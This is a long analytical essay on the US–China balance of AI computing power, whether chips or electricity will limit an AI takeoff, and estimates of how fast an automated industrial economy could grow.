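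The 7.2 figure comes from Epoch AI's estimate that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips it makes itself. Older estimates put China's share at 15%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the United States about 75% of the performance of AI supercomputers, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses the same split for all advanced chips.

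Spending figures support an estimate of about this size. The AI Futures Project notes that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and it estimates that each unit of compute cost them 60% more. Together, these figures imply that American companies gained about 6.4 times as much new compute.

China's share of AI computing power looks smaller when chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world total, but leaves out smuggled chips. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents raises the share to between 8% and 9%, close to the 10% from customs and production data.

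*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) gets much higher ratios because it counts only the chips made in one year. It projects that in 2026 American chip companies will make the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies 167,000. If three-quarters of the American output goes to the United States, it gets 5.17 million, 31 times China's supply. If smugglers take 4% of the American output, China gains another 276,000, more than it makes itself, and the ratio falls to between 11 and 12.

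Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) gives a range of 21 to 49 for the same situation without exports or smuggling. The higher number uses the speed of Blackwell chips at 4-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than 8-bit arithmetic but three times as fast on those chips. Huawei's chips and the H200 have no 4-bit mode. Laboratories still did most of their training at higher precision in 2025, so the lower number was the better guide to what they could train. With unlimited H200 exports, the lead in new chips could have fallen as low as 1.2 or 1.3 to 1 (the report gives both).

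More recent production figures give a similar result. If the world adds 35 million H100e in 2026 and the American share stays at 72%, the United States will receive about 25 million. Huawei and China's other chipmakers will produce about 1.1 million, so the ratio without imports would be 23 to 1. It falls to 15 to 1 if China also gets 90,000 H200s and 480,000 H100e of smuggled chips, the same amount as in 2025. Domestic production and these imports would together supply about half of the 3 to 4 million H100e China needs to keep its 10% share of the world's new chips. The American lead in the total stock is therefore probably growing, from about 7 to 1 at the end of 2025 to around 11 to 1 a year later, excluding rented chips.

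The AI Futures Project gets its much lower ratio by comparing single projects. It assumes that China puts two-thirds of its chips into a national project, which would then have 10% of the world's total, while the largest American company has 15–20%. The American lead is then only 1.5 or 2 to 1. China currently has 10% of the world's chips, so two-thirds of them would be about 7% of the total. OpenAI used about 11% of the chips running at the end of 2025, which gives a similar ratio of about 1.6 to 1. But China's chips would be difficult to pool because they are of many kinds and belong to hundreds of owners. The American government could also pool its country's chips, and the ratio would then return to 7 to 1.

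### From ratios to months

A ratio of chips is easier to compare with the speed of a takeoff as a length of time. If computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year and one country has *r* times as much as the other, the leader had the follower's present amount this many months ago:

*months of lead = 12 × ln(r) ÷ ln(g)*

At the recent growth rate of 2.5 times a year, a lead of 7.2 to 1 equals 26 months of growth. The lead between single projects is 1.5 or 2 to 1, which equals only 5 to 9 months.

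| Ratio | Compute grows 2.5 times a year | Compute grows 1.7 times a year | Compute grows 2.5 times and software efficiency 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 5 months | 9 months | 2 months |
| 2 to 1 | 9 months | 16 months | 4 months |
| 5 to 1 | 21 months | 36 months | 10 months |
| 7.2 to 1 | 26 months | 45 months | 12 months |
| 10 to 1 | 30 months | 52 months | 14 months |

If chip production slows to the 1.7-fold yearly growth that Dean's wafer limits imply, the same ratio means a longer lead, because it took the leader longer to build. The last column shows how long a follower needs to match the leader's best model if it learns every new method immediately and uses the same share of its compute for training as the leader. Better software then helps the follower as much as new chips do, so its delay is less than half as long as the lead in chips.

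This lag in months measures how far behind the follower is, but not how long it will take to catch up. The follower can catch up only by growing faster than the leader. If China's stock grew 3.5-fold a year and America's 2.5-fold, China would need almost six years to close a 7.2-fold gap.

### The view from Horinger

Satellite pictures of a Chinese data centre support a lead of about two years. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100e, which Epoch AI estimates is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. The largest American site had about 100,000 H100e in September 2024, nearly two years before Horinger reached 81,000.

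Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reconstructs the site's growth from satellite images taken since October 2023, when builders began clearing the land. The cooling towers show how much heat a building can shed, and so roughly how much power its chips can draw. Spinning fans leave coloured streaks in the images, a sign that the building is in use. The first AI building was running by June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August. Epoch AI combines these dates with Huawei's disclosures and the efficiency of the Ascend 910B and 910C chips it believes are inside to estimate the site's total computing power. The estimate could be far from the true figure because the images don't show which chips are in the racks or how many racks are full.

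Horinger has 170 megawatts of computing equipment, which provides about 480 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI's power figures for American data centres imply about 690 H100e per megawatt for H100s and about 1,200 for Blackwell chips. The Horinger site cost an estimated $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100e.

Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 104,000 H100e in December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028, when a building with Huawei's newer 950 chips should open. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million around then. If both projections hold, the largest American site will go from having 14 times Horinger's computing capacity to having 26 times. DeepSeek's planned site, also in Inner Mongolia, could narrow the gap. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites a Bloomberg report that the site would draw about a gigawatt and could begin partial operations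 in late 2027 or early 2028.

### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese compute

Chinese AI models are much less than 26 months behind American ones. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the Arena ranking, in which people choose between the answers of two unnamed models, with 1,503 points. The best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026). Under the usual chess-style rating formula, a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

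Divided American compute does not fully explain the seven-month gap, although seven months is close to the 5 to 9 months for single projects. The single-project ratio assumes that China pools its chips, which it has not done. The leading laboratories are much further apart in compute. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A tenfold ratio corresponds to 30 months in chips, or 14 months if Chinese laboratories learn every new method immediately.

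Leaks and copying probably explain much of the rest. Besides picking up American methods, Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of American models, which is known as distillation. A laboratory that sees a rival succeed with a method can also skip many of the experiments needed to find it and use more of its compute for the final training run. If the leader uses 10% of its research compute for final runs and the follower uses 30%, the follower can match the leader's final runs with a third of the chips.

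Rented chips may explain part of the gap too, since Chinese laboratories have more compute than the national figures show. Talent also plays a role, but the AI Futures Project warns against overstating it. Early reports said DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million, but later analysis put the company's costs closer to $1.6 billion, much of it for chips bought before the controls tightened.

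So the gap between models is a poor measure of what the two countries could do in a takeoff. A country whose best model is seven months behind might be able to run only a seventh as many copies as its rival. Leaks could also slow down if American laboratories kept their newest models for internal use. Chinese developers could not then distil those models, and their delay would move closer to the one expected from the difference in chips alone.

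### Preserving the lead or speeding up self-reliance

Supporters of the controls argue that American chip sales add to China's supply instead of replacing Huawei's chips. The Institute for Progress points out that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so it would sell its whole output even if Nvidia sold chips there too. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

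The AI Futures Project thinks better enforcement could preserve a strong American lead until 2035 or later, but that the lead would nearly vanish by 2030 under weak enforcement. BIS, which enforces the controls, has a budget of only about $200 million. CNAS has proposed spending another $57 million on enforcement, including $12 million for a register of AI chips and random checks that they are still where they should be.

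Opponents reply that controls give Chinese companies a protected market. Kessler defended the H200 rule by saying that sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", and Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for years that excluding American companies helps their Chinese rivals. A laboratory that cannot buy Nvidia chips has to get its software working on Huawei's. The bugs it finds help make those chips more useful to later customers, and its purchases fund more research and factories. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them.

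The H200 sales partly tested both sides' arguments. The United States offered China a better chip than any it could make, and Beijing kept most of them out to protect domestic chipmakers. This is evidence against the idea that sales would have slowed China's move toward self-reliance, and against the Institute for Progress's prediction that Chinese import restrictions would be short-lived. But the test came three years after the first broad controls. If Washington had never imposed them, the Chinese government might have cared less about replacing Nvidia, and the events of 2026 can't show whether it would have.

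Banning sales of Nvidia's chips to China increases demand for Huawei's, but Huawei cannot make many more chips while it is short of HBM. Restrictions on HBM and chipmaking machines keep its output low. The Institute for Progress therefore considers tighter equipment controls the best way to protect the US lead in the long term. It would ban all exports to China of immersion lithography machines, which SMIC uses to make Huawei's processors.

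Chinese self-reliance in chips would take years to pay off, so the argument for it is weakest if a takeoff comes soon. The AI Futures Project expected China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement of export controls stayed the same. It thought strict controls on key equipment and components could delay China's independence in chips until the late 2030s.

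## Whether chip production or broad industry runs short first

AI chips can't run without electricity, buildings and cooling equipment. Ordinary industry supplies all of these, so a shortage of transformers or construction workers could hold back a takeoff even if chip factories made enough chips.

### The smallest input sets the total

For one data centre, the number of chips in use is:

*usable chips = min(chips delivered, chips that the power supply can run, chips that the building can house and cool)*

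If a company has 100,000 chips, power for 80,000 and cooling for 120,000, it can run 80,000. Buying more chips would not increase that number. Adding power would, until there was enough for all 100,000, and after that the company would also need more chips.

The same test gives a rough picture of 2026. Nvidia will make about 6 million AI chips this year. If each needs 2 kilowatts, including everything around it, together they need about 12 gigawatts.

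But 2 kilowatts is probably too low. A Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 system accounts for about 2.1 kilowatts of computing equipment before cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies equipment power by about 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others, to estimate power for the whole site. That gives 2.5 to 2.9 kilowatts per chip. In a separate estimate, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated maximum power by 2.5, which gives 3 kilowatts for a Blackwell chip rated at 1.2 kilowatts.

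Nvidia's chips would then need 15 to 18 gigawatts. Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of the world's new AI computing power, so if other companies' chips are about as efficient, all the AI chips made in 2026 would need roughly 23 to 27 gigawatts.

The available figures for new capacity are not precise enough to show whether that much power is coming. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, expects the world's data centres to use 565 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, up from 447 in 2025. Averaged over the year, the increase is 13.5 gigawatts for data centres of every kind. This is much less than the 23 to 27 gigawatts the new AI chips would draw if they all ran at full power at once, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Gartner's figure measures consumption over the whole year, and a chip that starts work in November adds very little to it.

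Patel estimates that the United States will add about 20 gigawatts of power in 2026. If 72% of the new chips go there, they will need 17 to 19 gigawatts. That would leave the country with just enough power, but these estimates could be off by much more than the 1 to 3 gigawatt margin.

*Power Is the First AI Policy*, from the New York University research institute NYU DRI, gives a much lower figure. It reports 12 gigawatts of US data centre capacity planned for 2026, with nearly half delayed or cancelled. If only 6 or 7 gigawatts opened, about two-thirds of the new American chips would have no data centre to run in, and their owners would hardly be competing for more. NYU DRI also puts the world's data centre consumption this year at over 1,000 terawatt-hours, almost twice what Gartner expects.

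Lists of planned projects are a poor measure of capacity. OpenAI's Stargate programme had 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April 2026, while its American sites should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* compares the main forecasts of data centre electricity use and calls one based on equipment shipments the best technical baseline for American demand. Forecasters who start from announced projects have to guess how many will be completed.

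### The case that power is short

Many people in the industry say that power is the main limit. *Quanta warns power shortages may stall next server growth wave* (Lee) reports that the president of Quanta, a large server maker, called electricity the most serious constraint on AI servers in December 2025, ahead of memory. *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers*, a June 2026 analysis by the Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES, also called power the main constraint. According to DIGITIMES, enough electricity existed, and the question at that month's trade shows was whether it could arrive on time.

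The delays are mostly in grid connections and heavy electrical equipment. A data centre needs transformers to bring high-voltage electricity down to a level its equipment can use. Before the AI boom, buyers waited 24 to 30 months for a transformer, and NYU DRI says some now wait four or five years. Makers of the largest gas turbines have sold most of what they can build before about 2029.

AI companies have responded by generating electricity on site, usually with smaller gas turbines. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites an xAI data centre that brought 140 megawatts online in 122 days. That much power would run about 50,000 Blackwell chips. DIGITIMES reports growing interest in fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it.

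On-site power costs more, but chip owners can afford it. A chip that draws 3 kilowatts all year uses about 26,000 kilowatt-hours, or $2,100 worth of electricity at 8 cents each. If the chip costs $40,000 and lasts five years, it loses $8,000 in value a year. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined yearly cost of the chip and its electricity by only about a fifth. Ostrovsky makes the same argument without these numbers and concludes that American power supply will "probably" keep up with data centres.

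The existing grid also has a lot of spare capacity for most of the year, because grid companies build for the few hours when demand peaks. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American grids could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%. For a site that runs constantly, that is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. A laboratory would accept this during a takeoff to get connected earlier, but it would still need transformers and power lines.

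Data centres can also be finished late. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on equipment and data centres in the quarter ending in September 2026, less than the $50 billion it had forecast, according to The Standard's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. A Microsoft executive said the shortfall was due to other companies delivering capacity late, but did not say whether those companies were waiting for power, buildings or servers.

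### The case that chips are short

TSMC has a strong reason to find out whether its customers can power their chips, because it would be left with expensive empty fabs if they couldn't. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, reports that the company now checks cloud companies' finances, construction and electricity supply before it decides how much to expand, and has sent a team to inspect data centre projects in the United States. In October it told investors that demand still exceeded supply after allowing for these factors, and that the shortage would get worse in 2027.

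TSMC also had a reason to sound confident, because Asian chip shares were falling at the time. But its chief executive, C. C. Wei, had said much the same in June, when he told reporters, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). A company trying to look good would not normally admit that it was letting its customers down.

The order of events also suggests that the main shortage has moved from power to chips. The Stack reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2025 that the industry's bottleneck was perhaps power and might later move to chips. TSMC's most advanced lines filled up over the following months, and Wei said in January 2026 that TSMC's wafers were now the limit. Quanta's warning about electricity came between those two statements. The DIGITIMES statement in June does not fit this sequence, so power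 was still a problem.

### How both can be right

The smallest-input test applies to each site separately. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips and power for 60,000, while a laboratory has 60,000 chips and power for 100,000. Between them they have 160,000 chips and enough power for all of them, but only 120,000 chips are running. The cloud company complains about power and the laboratory complains about chips, and both are right. In general:

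*chips in use = sum over sites of min(chips, power, space) ≤ min(total chips, total power, total space)*

Companies can close the gap by trading. If the cloud company put its 40,000 idle chips in the laboratory's building, all 160,000 would run. Rental deals like Anthropic's for Colossus 1 already shift computing capacity between companies, and a government that took control of several companies' chips could do so faster. Such sharing makes national totals more important relative to local power shortages.

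A power shortage can also make the chip shortage worse. *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that power is now the main constraint and that AI capability depends on available power multiplied by how efficiently a company uses it. Much of the efficiency gain comes from new chips, so a company short of electricity has a reason to replace its old ones, which adds to the queue of orders at TSMC.

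The evidence for late 2026 suggests that chips are a tighter limit than power worldwide, though power is short in many places. That evidence comes mainly from TSMC's own checks. A modest change in the supply of either would probably make power the tighter limit.

### How fast power has to grow

Whether power becomes the main limit depends largely on how quickly chip production grows. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the electrical power of the computing equipment at the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Computing capacity at the largest site has doubled every seven months. Power therefore grows 2.3-fold a year and computing capacity 3.3-fold, so each watt does about 43% more computing every year.

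If new AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the power it needs therefore grows about 1.75-fold. If growth slows to 1.7-fold, as Dean expects once wafers limit production, the need for new power grows by only about a fifth a year. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full load. Starting from there, the new power required each year is:

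| Year | Chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year | Chip sales grow 1.7-fold from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 23 gigawatts | 23 gigawatts |
| 2027 | 39 gigawatts | 27 gigawatts |
| 2028 | 69 gigawatts | 32 gigawatts |

With the faster growth, American AI chips would need about 116 gigawatts by the end of 2028. Ostrovsky says that American AI data centres could reach 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, and compares this with the 120 gigawatts that all of American industry used on average in 2025. Suppliers of turbines, transformers and grid connections would have to deliver in two years what people now expect in four, so power would very likely become the main limit. With the slower growth, American AI chips would need about 80 gigawatts by the end of 2028, which looks difficult but possible.

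Amazon added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025 and expects to double its total by the end of 2027. Doubling in two years would mean growth of about 41% a year, well below the 75% in the faster case, though Amazon's total includes power for ordinary servers as well as AI.

Builders can keep up with a planned increase more easily than with an unexpected one. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, less time than TSMC needs to build a new fab. Money is also a limit, because the five largest American buyers' spending on equipment and buildings was on course to overtake what their businesses brought in by the third quarter of 2026. But based on a study of Anthropic, Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

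### What AI could add before robots arrive

So far, people have been building the power stations, data centres and fabs. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider what happens when AI can do most mental work and then begins to take over physical work. They describe three stages in the paper, which they call a rough research note.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, so that an AI could watch what they do and advise them as they go. It could also plan whole factories and coordinate large construction projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the possible gain by comparing average workers and firms with the best ones:

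| Source of the gain | Increase in physical output |
|---|---|
| Average workers become as productive as the best | About 2 times |
| Average firms become as well run as the best | About 3 times |
| Office workers move to manual jobs | About 2 times |
| All three together | About 10 times |

This is a one-time gain, so it has no doubling time. The estimate is also probably too high. The best firms are productive partly because they employ the best workers, so multiplying the gains from better firms and better workers counts some of the same advantage twice. Good firms also tend to have better machines, which AI advice would not provide. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this by comparing the average firm with a firm two standard deviations better instead of three, but this is only a rough correction.

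Fabs would gain much less than tenfold. TSMC's advanced lines already run day and night near full capacity, and machine speed limits them more than staff speed does. Even an optimistic guess was that better yields and less downtime would raise output only 1.4-fold. Good planning would help building sites more, because crews often wait for materials or for one another. So this stage would probably ease shortages of power and buildings more than the shortage of chips.

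### Robot factories and beyond

In the second stage, robots and other machines do the physical work, including making more robots. Many specialised factories would make parts for one another and together could reproduce the whole system, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

The number of industrial robots in the world last doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast it could double if robots used today's physical technology but had unlimited AI to control them.

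One estimate compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note has billions, evidently by mistake). If it produced only factories and machines, it could match its existing stock in about two years. Factories without people could run all night, and better management might shorten the time by a factor of two to four. But the calculation leaves out the cost of human labour and the time needed to build a factory.

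The other method is to estimate how quickly a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock at twice the average pace would do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that cost is based on the robot's maker spreading the cost of its factory over about ten years. If the number of robots is to double every year, the maker has to build new factories and recover their cost in a year. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to one or two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace much of the paid mental work in making robots.

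The note's main estimate is a doubling time of about a year, though elsewhere it gives "a few years". The longer figure seems safer for the early period, when every robot factory would be competing for the same motors and machine tools.

Growth would then speed up, because manufacturers learn to produce things more cheaply as they make more of them. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the doubling time halves. Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. The world would have 512 times as many robots after five years and three months.

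The third stage is nanotechnology, in which machines the size of bacteria or smaller build things from the atoms up. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, so small machines might too. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, and Davidson and Hadshar suggest that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks at the fastest. This is weak evidence, because fruit flies can't do industrial work such as building power stations. It also does little to help predict shortages in the next few years, unless superhuman AI invents such machines before the industrial explosion begins.

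### An economy that builds its own workers

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar doubling time from different data. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, assumes AI that can do human mental work at a competitive cost but no other new technology. He argues that such an AI could also operate robots, and that robots would be cheap. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker day and night would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks.

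Binder uses the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, along with tables of the buildings and machines each industry owns. In the standard input-output equation, *x = Ax + d*, final buyers take *d*. An economy that grew as fast as it could would put all of *d* into new capacity:

*x = Ax + gBx*

Here *B* lists the machines and buildings each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, and *g* is the growth rate. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest *g* that such an economy can sustain when every industry grows at the same rate. Binder finds that the American economy of 2017, with robots in place of workers, could double its output roughly every year. Tables from other rich countries give similar results.

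Real economies grow far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder estimates that an automated economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output and people consumed the rest.

He finds that construction delays lengthen the doubling time to somewhat less than two years. A simplified model shows why delays matter. Let *k* be the value of the equipment needed to produce a dollar's worth of new equipment a year, and let *τ* be the time between paying for equipment and putting it to work. If the economy reinvests everything, then:

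*g × k × e<sup>gτ</sup> = 1*

For American manufacturing in 2022, *k* was about 2.1. The table gives the doubling time, ln(2) ÷ *g*, for that value of *k* and for factories that produce twice as much with the same equipment.

| Delay before new equipment works | Manufacturing as in 2022 | Twice as productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 years | 0.7 years |
| 1 year | 2.0 years | 1.3 years |
| 3 years | 2.9 years | 2.0 years |

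Doubling productivity halves the doubling time if new capacity produces without delay, but cuts it by only about a third if the delay is three years. New fabs take three to five years to reach full output, so clever management would help them less than it would help a car plant. AI and robots would have to shorten construction and installation as well as raise productivity.

### Why the averages may miss chips

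Robots and the chips to run them make up only a small share of output in Binder's calculation. Even if they cost ten times as much, growth would barely slow. This is a good reason to think an automated economy could afford enough fabs in the long run.

The growth calculation is weaker evidence about the first few years. The 2017 tables describe American factories, and in 2019 the United States still had no factory making logic chips below 10 nanometres. The semiconductor entry therefore reflects chips for cars, PCs and appliances much more than the processors that run leading AIs. The calculation also assumes that every industry already has the right size relative to the others, while the real economy would start with a few hundred EUV machines and one company able to make them.

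Binder's separate model of the transition, which covers 71 industries, gives much slower growth at first. Total output takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment. Robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Meanwhile, investors bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods rise.

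He also considers the possibility that AI cannot do some tasks. If people still have to do one task in 20, he argues, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. But this requires that the freed workers can learn the task. If it were polishing mirrors for EUV machines, for example, even a large number of former accountants would be of little help for the first few years. Davidson and Hadshar similarly acknowledge that one type of equipment that is unusually hard to make more cheaply could slow the growth of everything that depends on it.

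### Putting the doubling times side by side

| What doubles | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of new AI chips | 9 months | Sales since 2024 |
| Power of the largest AI data centre | 10 months | Sites since mid-2024 |
| Power needed by new AI chips | 15 months | Sales growth and gains in efficiency |
| Output of a fully automated economy | 1–2 years | Binder's calculation |
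| Number of robots, once they build one another | 1 year to a few years | Davidson and Hadshar's estimate |
| Electricity after AI can do mental work | 4 years, then 2 | Binder's transition model |
| Industrial robots today | 6 years | Most recent doubling |
| TSMC's total production capacity | 8–14 years | The company's usual growth rate |

New AI computing power seems to be growing faster than even a fully automated economy would. But computing power is a poor measure of how fast the chip industry is expanding. 박 reports that TSMC's capacity has historically grown by about 5% to 9% a year, doubling every 8 to 14 years. AI computing power has grown so much faster because chip designs improved and TSMC shifted wafers to AI chips from other products.

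Once few of those wafers are left, growth will depend more on new fabs and machines. TSMC is now expanding its advanced lines much faster than its average, and ASML plans to build about 30% more EUV machines a year. But both are growing more slowly than the automated industry Binder describes. In a long industrial boom, chip production could therefore go from the fastest-growing part of the economy to one of the parts limiting its growth.

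### Chips for robots, and industry for fabs

Robots need chips to see, plan and move. If 30 million robots each needed a quarter of an H100e, which is only an assumption, they would need 7.5 million H100e, about a fifth of what the world will probably add in 2026. At one H100e each, they would need almost that whole year's supply. A billion robots at a quarter of an H100e each would need 250 million, twice what the world would have at the end of 2027 if sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

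Robots would compete with AI research for AI chips. A laboratory whose AI was improving every month might not want to give up research computing for robots that would take a year or two to bring any benefit. So the industrial explosion could start late simply because chips were worth more in data centres. But if many chips were idle for lack of power, a robot that helped build a power station could let them run, and its own chip might be worth more in the robot than in a data centre.

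Fabs need broad industry just as much. They use extremely pure chemicals and gases, large amounts of water, steady electricity, and machines from hundreds of specialised suppliers. Building a fab also takes many of the same electricians, pipefitters and transformers as building a data centre. During the boom that Binder describes, fab builders would have to outbid robot factories and power companies for these workers and equipment.

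Chipmakers could usually afford to outbid other industries for scarce workers and parts. The Blackwell chips from one wafer sell for nearly $800,000 if the wafer yields 19 or 20 chips at $40,000 each, so a few months' delay costs far more than extra wages for electricians. But higher bids alone could not produce a second ASML, because its suppliers would first have to train people and build their own machines, which would need motors, sensors and chips.

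General industry therefore limits chip production even when there are enough factories of most kinds. A few specialised goods are likely to run short long before steel or cement.

### Which shortage comes when

The periods here start when AI can do most mental work, on the assumption that this happens within the next few years.

| Period | Likeliest shortage | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
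| First year | AI chips, with power short at many sites | Taking all EUV capacity for AI, or long delays in connecting data centres |
| Years one to three | Advanced fabs and their machines | Chip sales that keep growing 2.5-fold a year, or much slower growth in power |
| Later | Electricity and heavy equipment, if robots can build fabs | Lithography or another step that robots cannot expand quickly |

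In the first year, almost all the new chips would come from existing fabs and go into buildings already under construction. AI could quickly find more power by scheduling data centres around peak demand, replacing old chips and shutting down ordinary servers. AI-optimised servers account for 31% of data centre electricity in 2026, according to Gartner, so some of the rest could be redirected to AI. Extra chips would have to come from switching phone and PC production to AI chips, which would take about half a year.

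If chip production grew enough, power would run short before chips. If every EUV machine in the world worked on AI hardware, they could make enough chips each year to use about 85 gigawatts, more than three times what AI chips need in 2026. No plausible programme of gas turbines and grid connections could add that much power in a year. A government that took over the fabs would therefore have to take over a lot of power too, or many of its chips would sit unused. A long halt to new grid connections in a major data centre region could also make power run short first, even if chip supply didn't increase.

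Over the next two years, fabs and lithography machines look like the more serious limit. AI-directed workers could build power stations and data centres faster, and in Binder's transition model electricity doubles in four years. The United States uses about 450 gigawatts on average, so doubling its supply would add more than four times the 100 gigawatts that AI data centres might need by 2030. Much of the added power would go to new factories, but AI companies could outbid most of them. However, if the chip industry managed to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, power would run short before the extra generating capacity was ready.

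Later, robots could build fabs, and chip production would probably become easier to expand because it takes up so little of the economy's total output. Binder expects oil to be the only raw material that really runs short. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would still grow, but with a doubling time closer to two years than one. Davidson and Hadshar also think energy would eventually limit growth, though only at an enormous scale. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 100 trillion robots that each used as much power as a human body.

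## How takeoff speed decides between a compute lead and a factory lead

In the first year of a takeoff, AI chips will probably run short before power or general industry does, and later the order may reverse. The argument that chips could decide a fast takeoff relies on this. It has four premises:

1. A country or company with the best AI software gains power in proportion to the chips it can use.
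2. During a fast takeoff, almost all of its chips come from the existing stock and existing fabs.
3. A rival cannot turn its ordinary factories to making advanced chips in that time.
4. The leader can turn its early advantage into lasting industrial strength.

The premises about chip supply are fairly safe if takeoff lasts about a year. It is less certain what the leader can do with its advantage afterwards.

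### What a leader gains from more chips

Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, but research output usually less than doubles. The number of chips also affects how good the best model can be. According to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Rhodium Group's comparison of American and Chinese strengths across the AI industry, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly discussed this gap with investors in May 2026. He reportedly said the largest American models had 800 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses for each token), while Chinese developers were stuck at tens of billions because they lacked computing power.

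It is less certain whether more and better AI makes a country more powerful. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes the export controls, finds it hard to imagine that a six- or nine-month lead in chips would decide a conflict between the United States and China. It points to the war in Iran, where the United States had faster chips, better planes and better intelligence but could neither make the government surrender nor keep the Strait of Hormuz open.

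But that example involves today's AI. In a fast takeoff, six months might separate an AI that matches human researchers from one that far surpasses them. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an older, influential essay from Situational Awareness, predicted that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to nuclear weapons.

The power of the leader in AI may jump when its models learn to do something new, instead of rising in proportion to its chips. Computer security already offers a small example. Anthropic's Mythos model finds unknown flaws in software, and China cannot fix those flaws until its own models can find them too. Rhodium Group reports that Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security company 360, calls this "one-way transparency". Running more copies of a weaker model might not help China much.

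A commentator published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that any such advantage would last unless it was immediately decisive. The United States lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb after four years, without having used it to stop the Soviet programme, so a leader in AI might also hold back or wait too long.

### Timing and chip policy

New fabs take years to build, so the leader in a one-year takeoff can use only existing chips and those that existing fabs produce.

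New chip policy seems almost pointless whether takeoff is fast or slow. If takeoff comes within two years, subsidies for fabs will come too late to affect it. If AI adds a few percentage points to annual economic growth, chips and AI services will spread to whoever can profit from them, and the countries that use AI best will gain more than those that make the chips.

The argument works better against fab subsidies than against export controls. A ban on selling finished chips cuts a rival's supply within months, while a ban on lithography machines takes years to have much effect. Many possible takeoffs fall between the two extremes. One that began in 2032 would use fabs that companies are starting to build now, even if it lasted only six months. The takeoff's start date therefore matters as well as its length, because both sides can build fabs before it begins.

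### What a rival's factories can make

Factories can change products quickly in an emergency. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, pointed out that American car factories switched to making aircraft during the Second World War. Ukraine now makes several million drones a year, and he guesses it made only a few hundred a year at the start of its war with Russia. He expects a company with superintelligence to buy car factories and convert them to make robots, because cars and robots need similar parts and materials.

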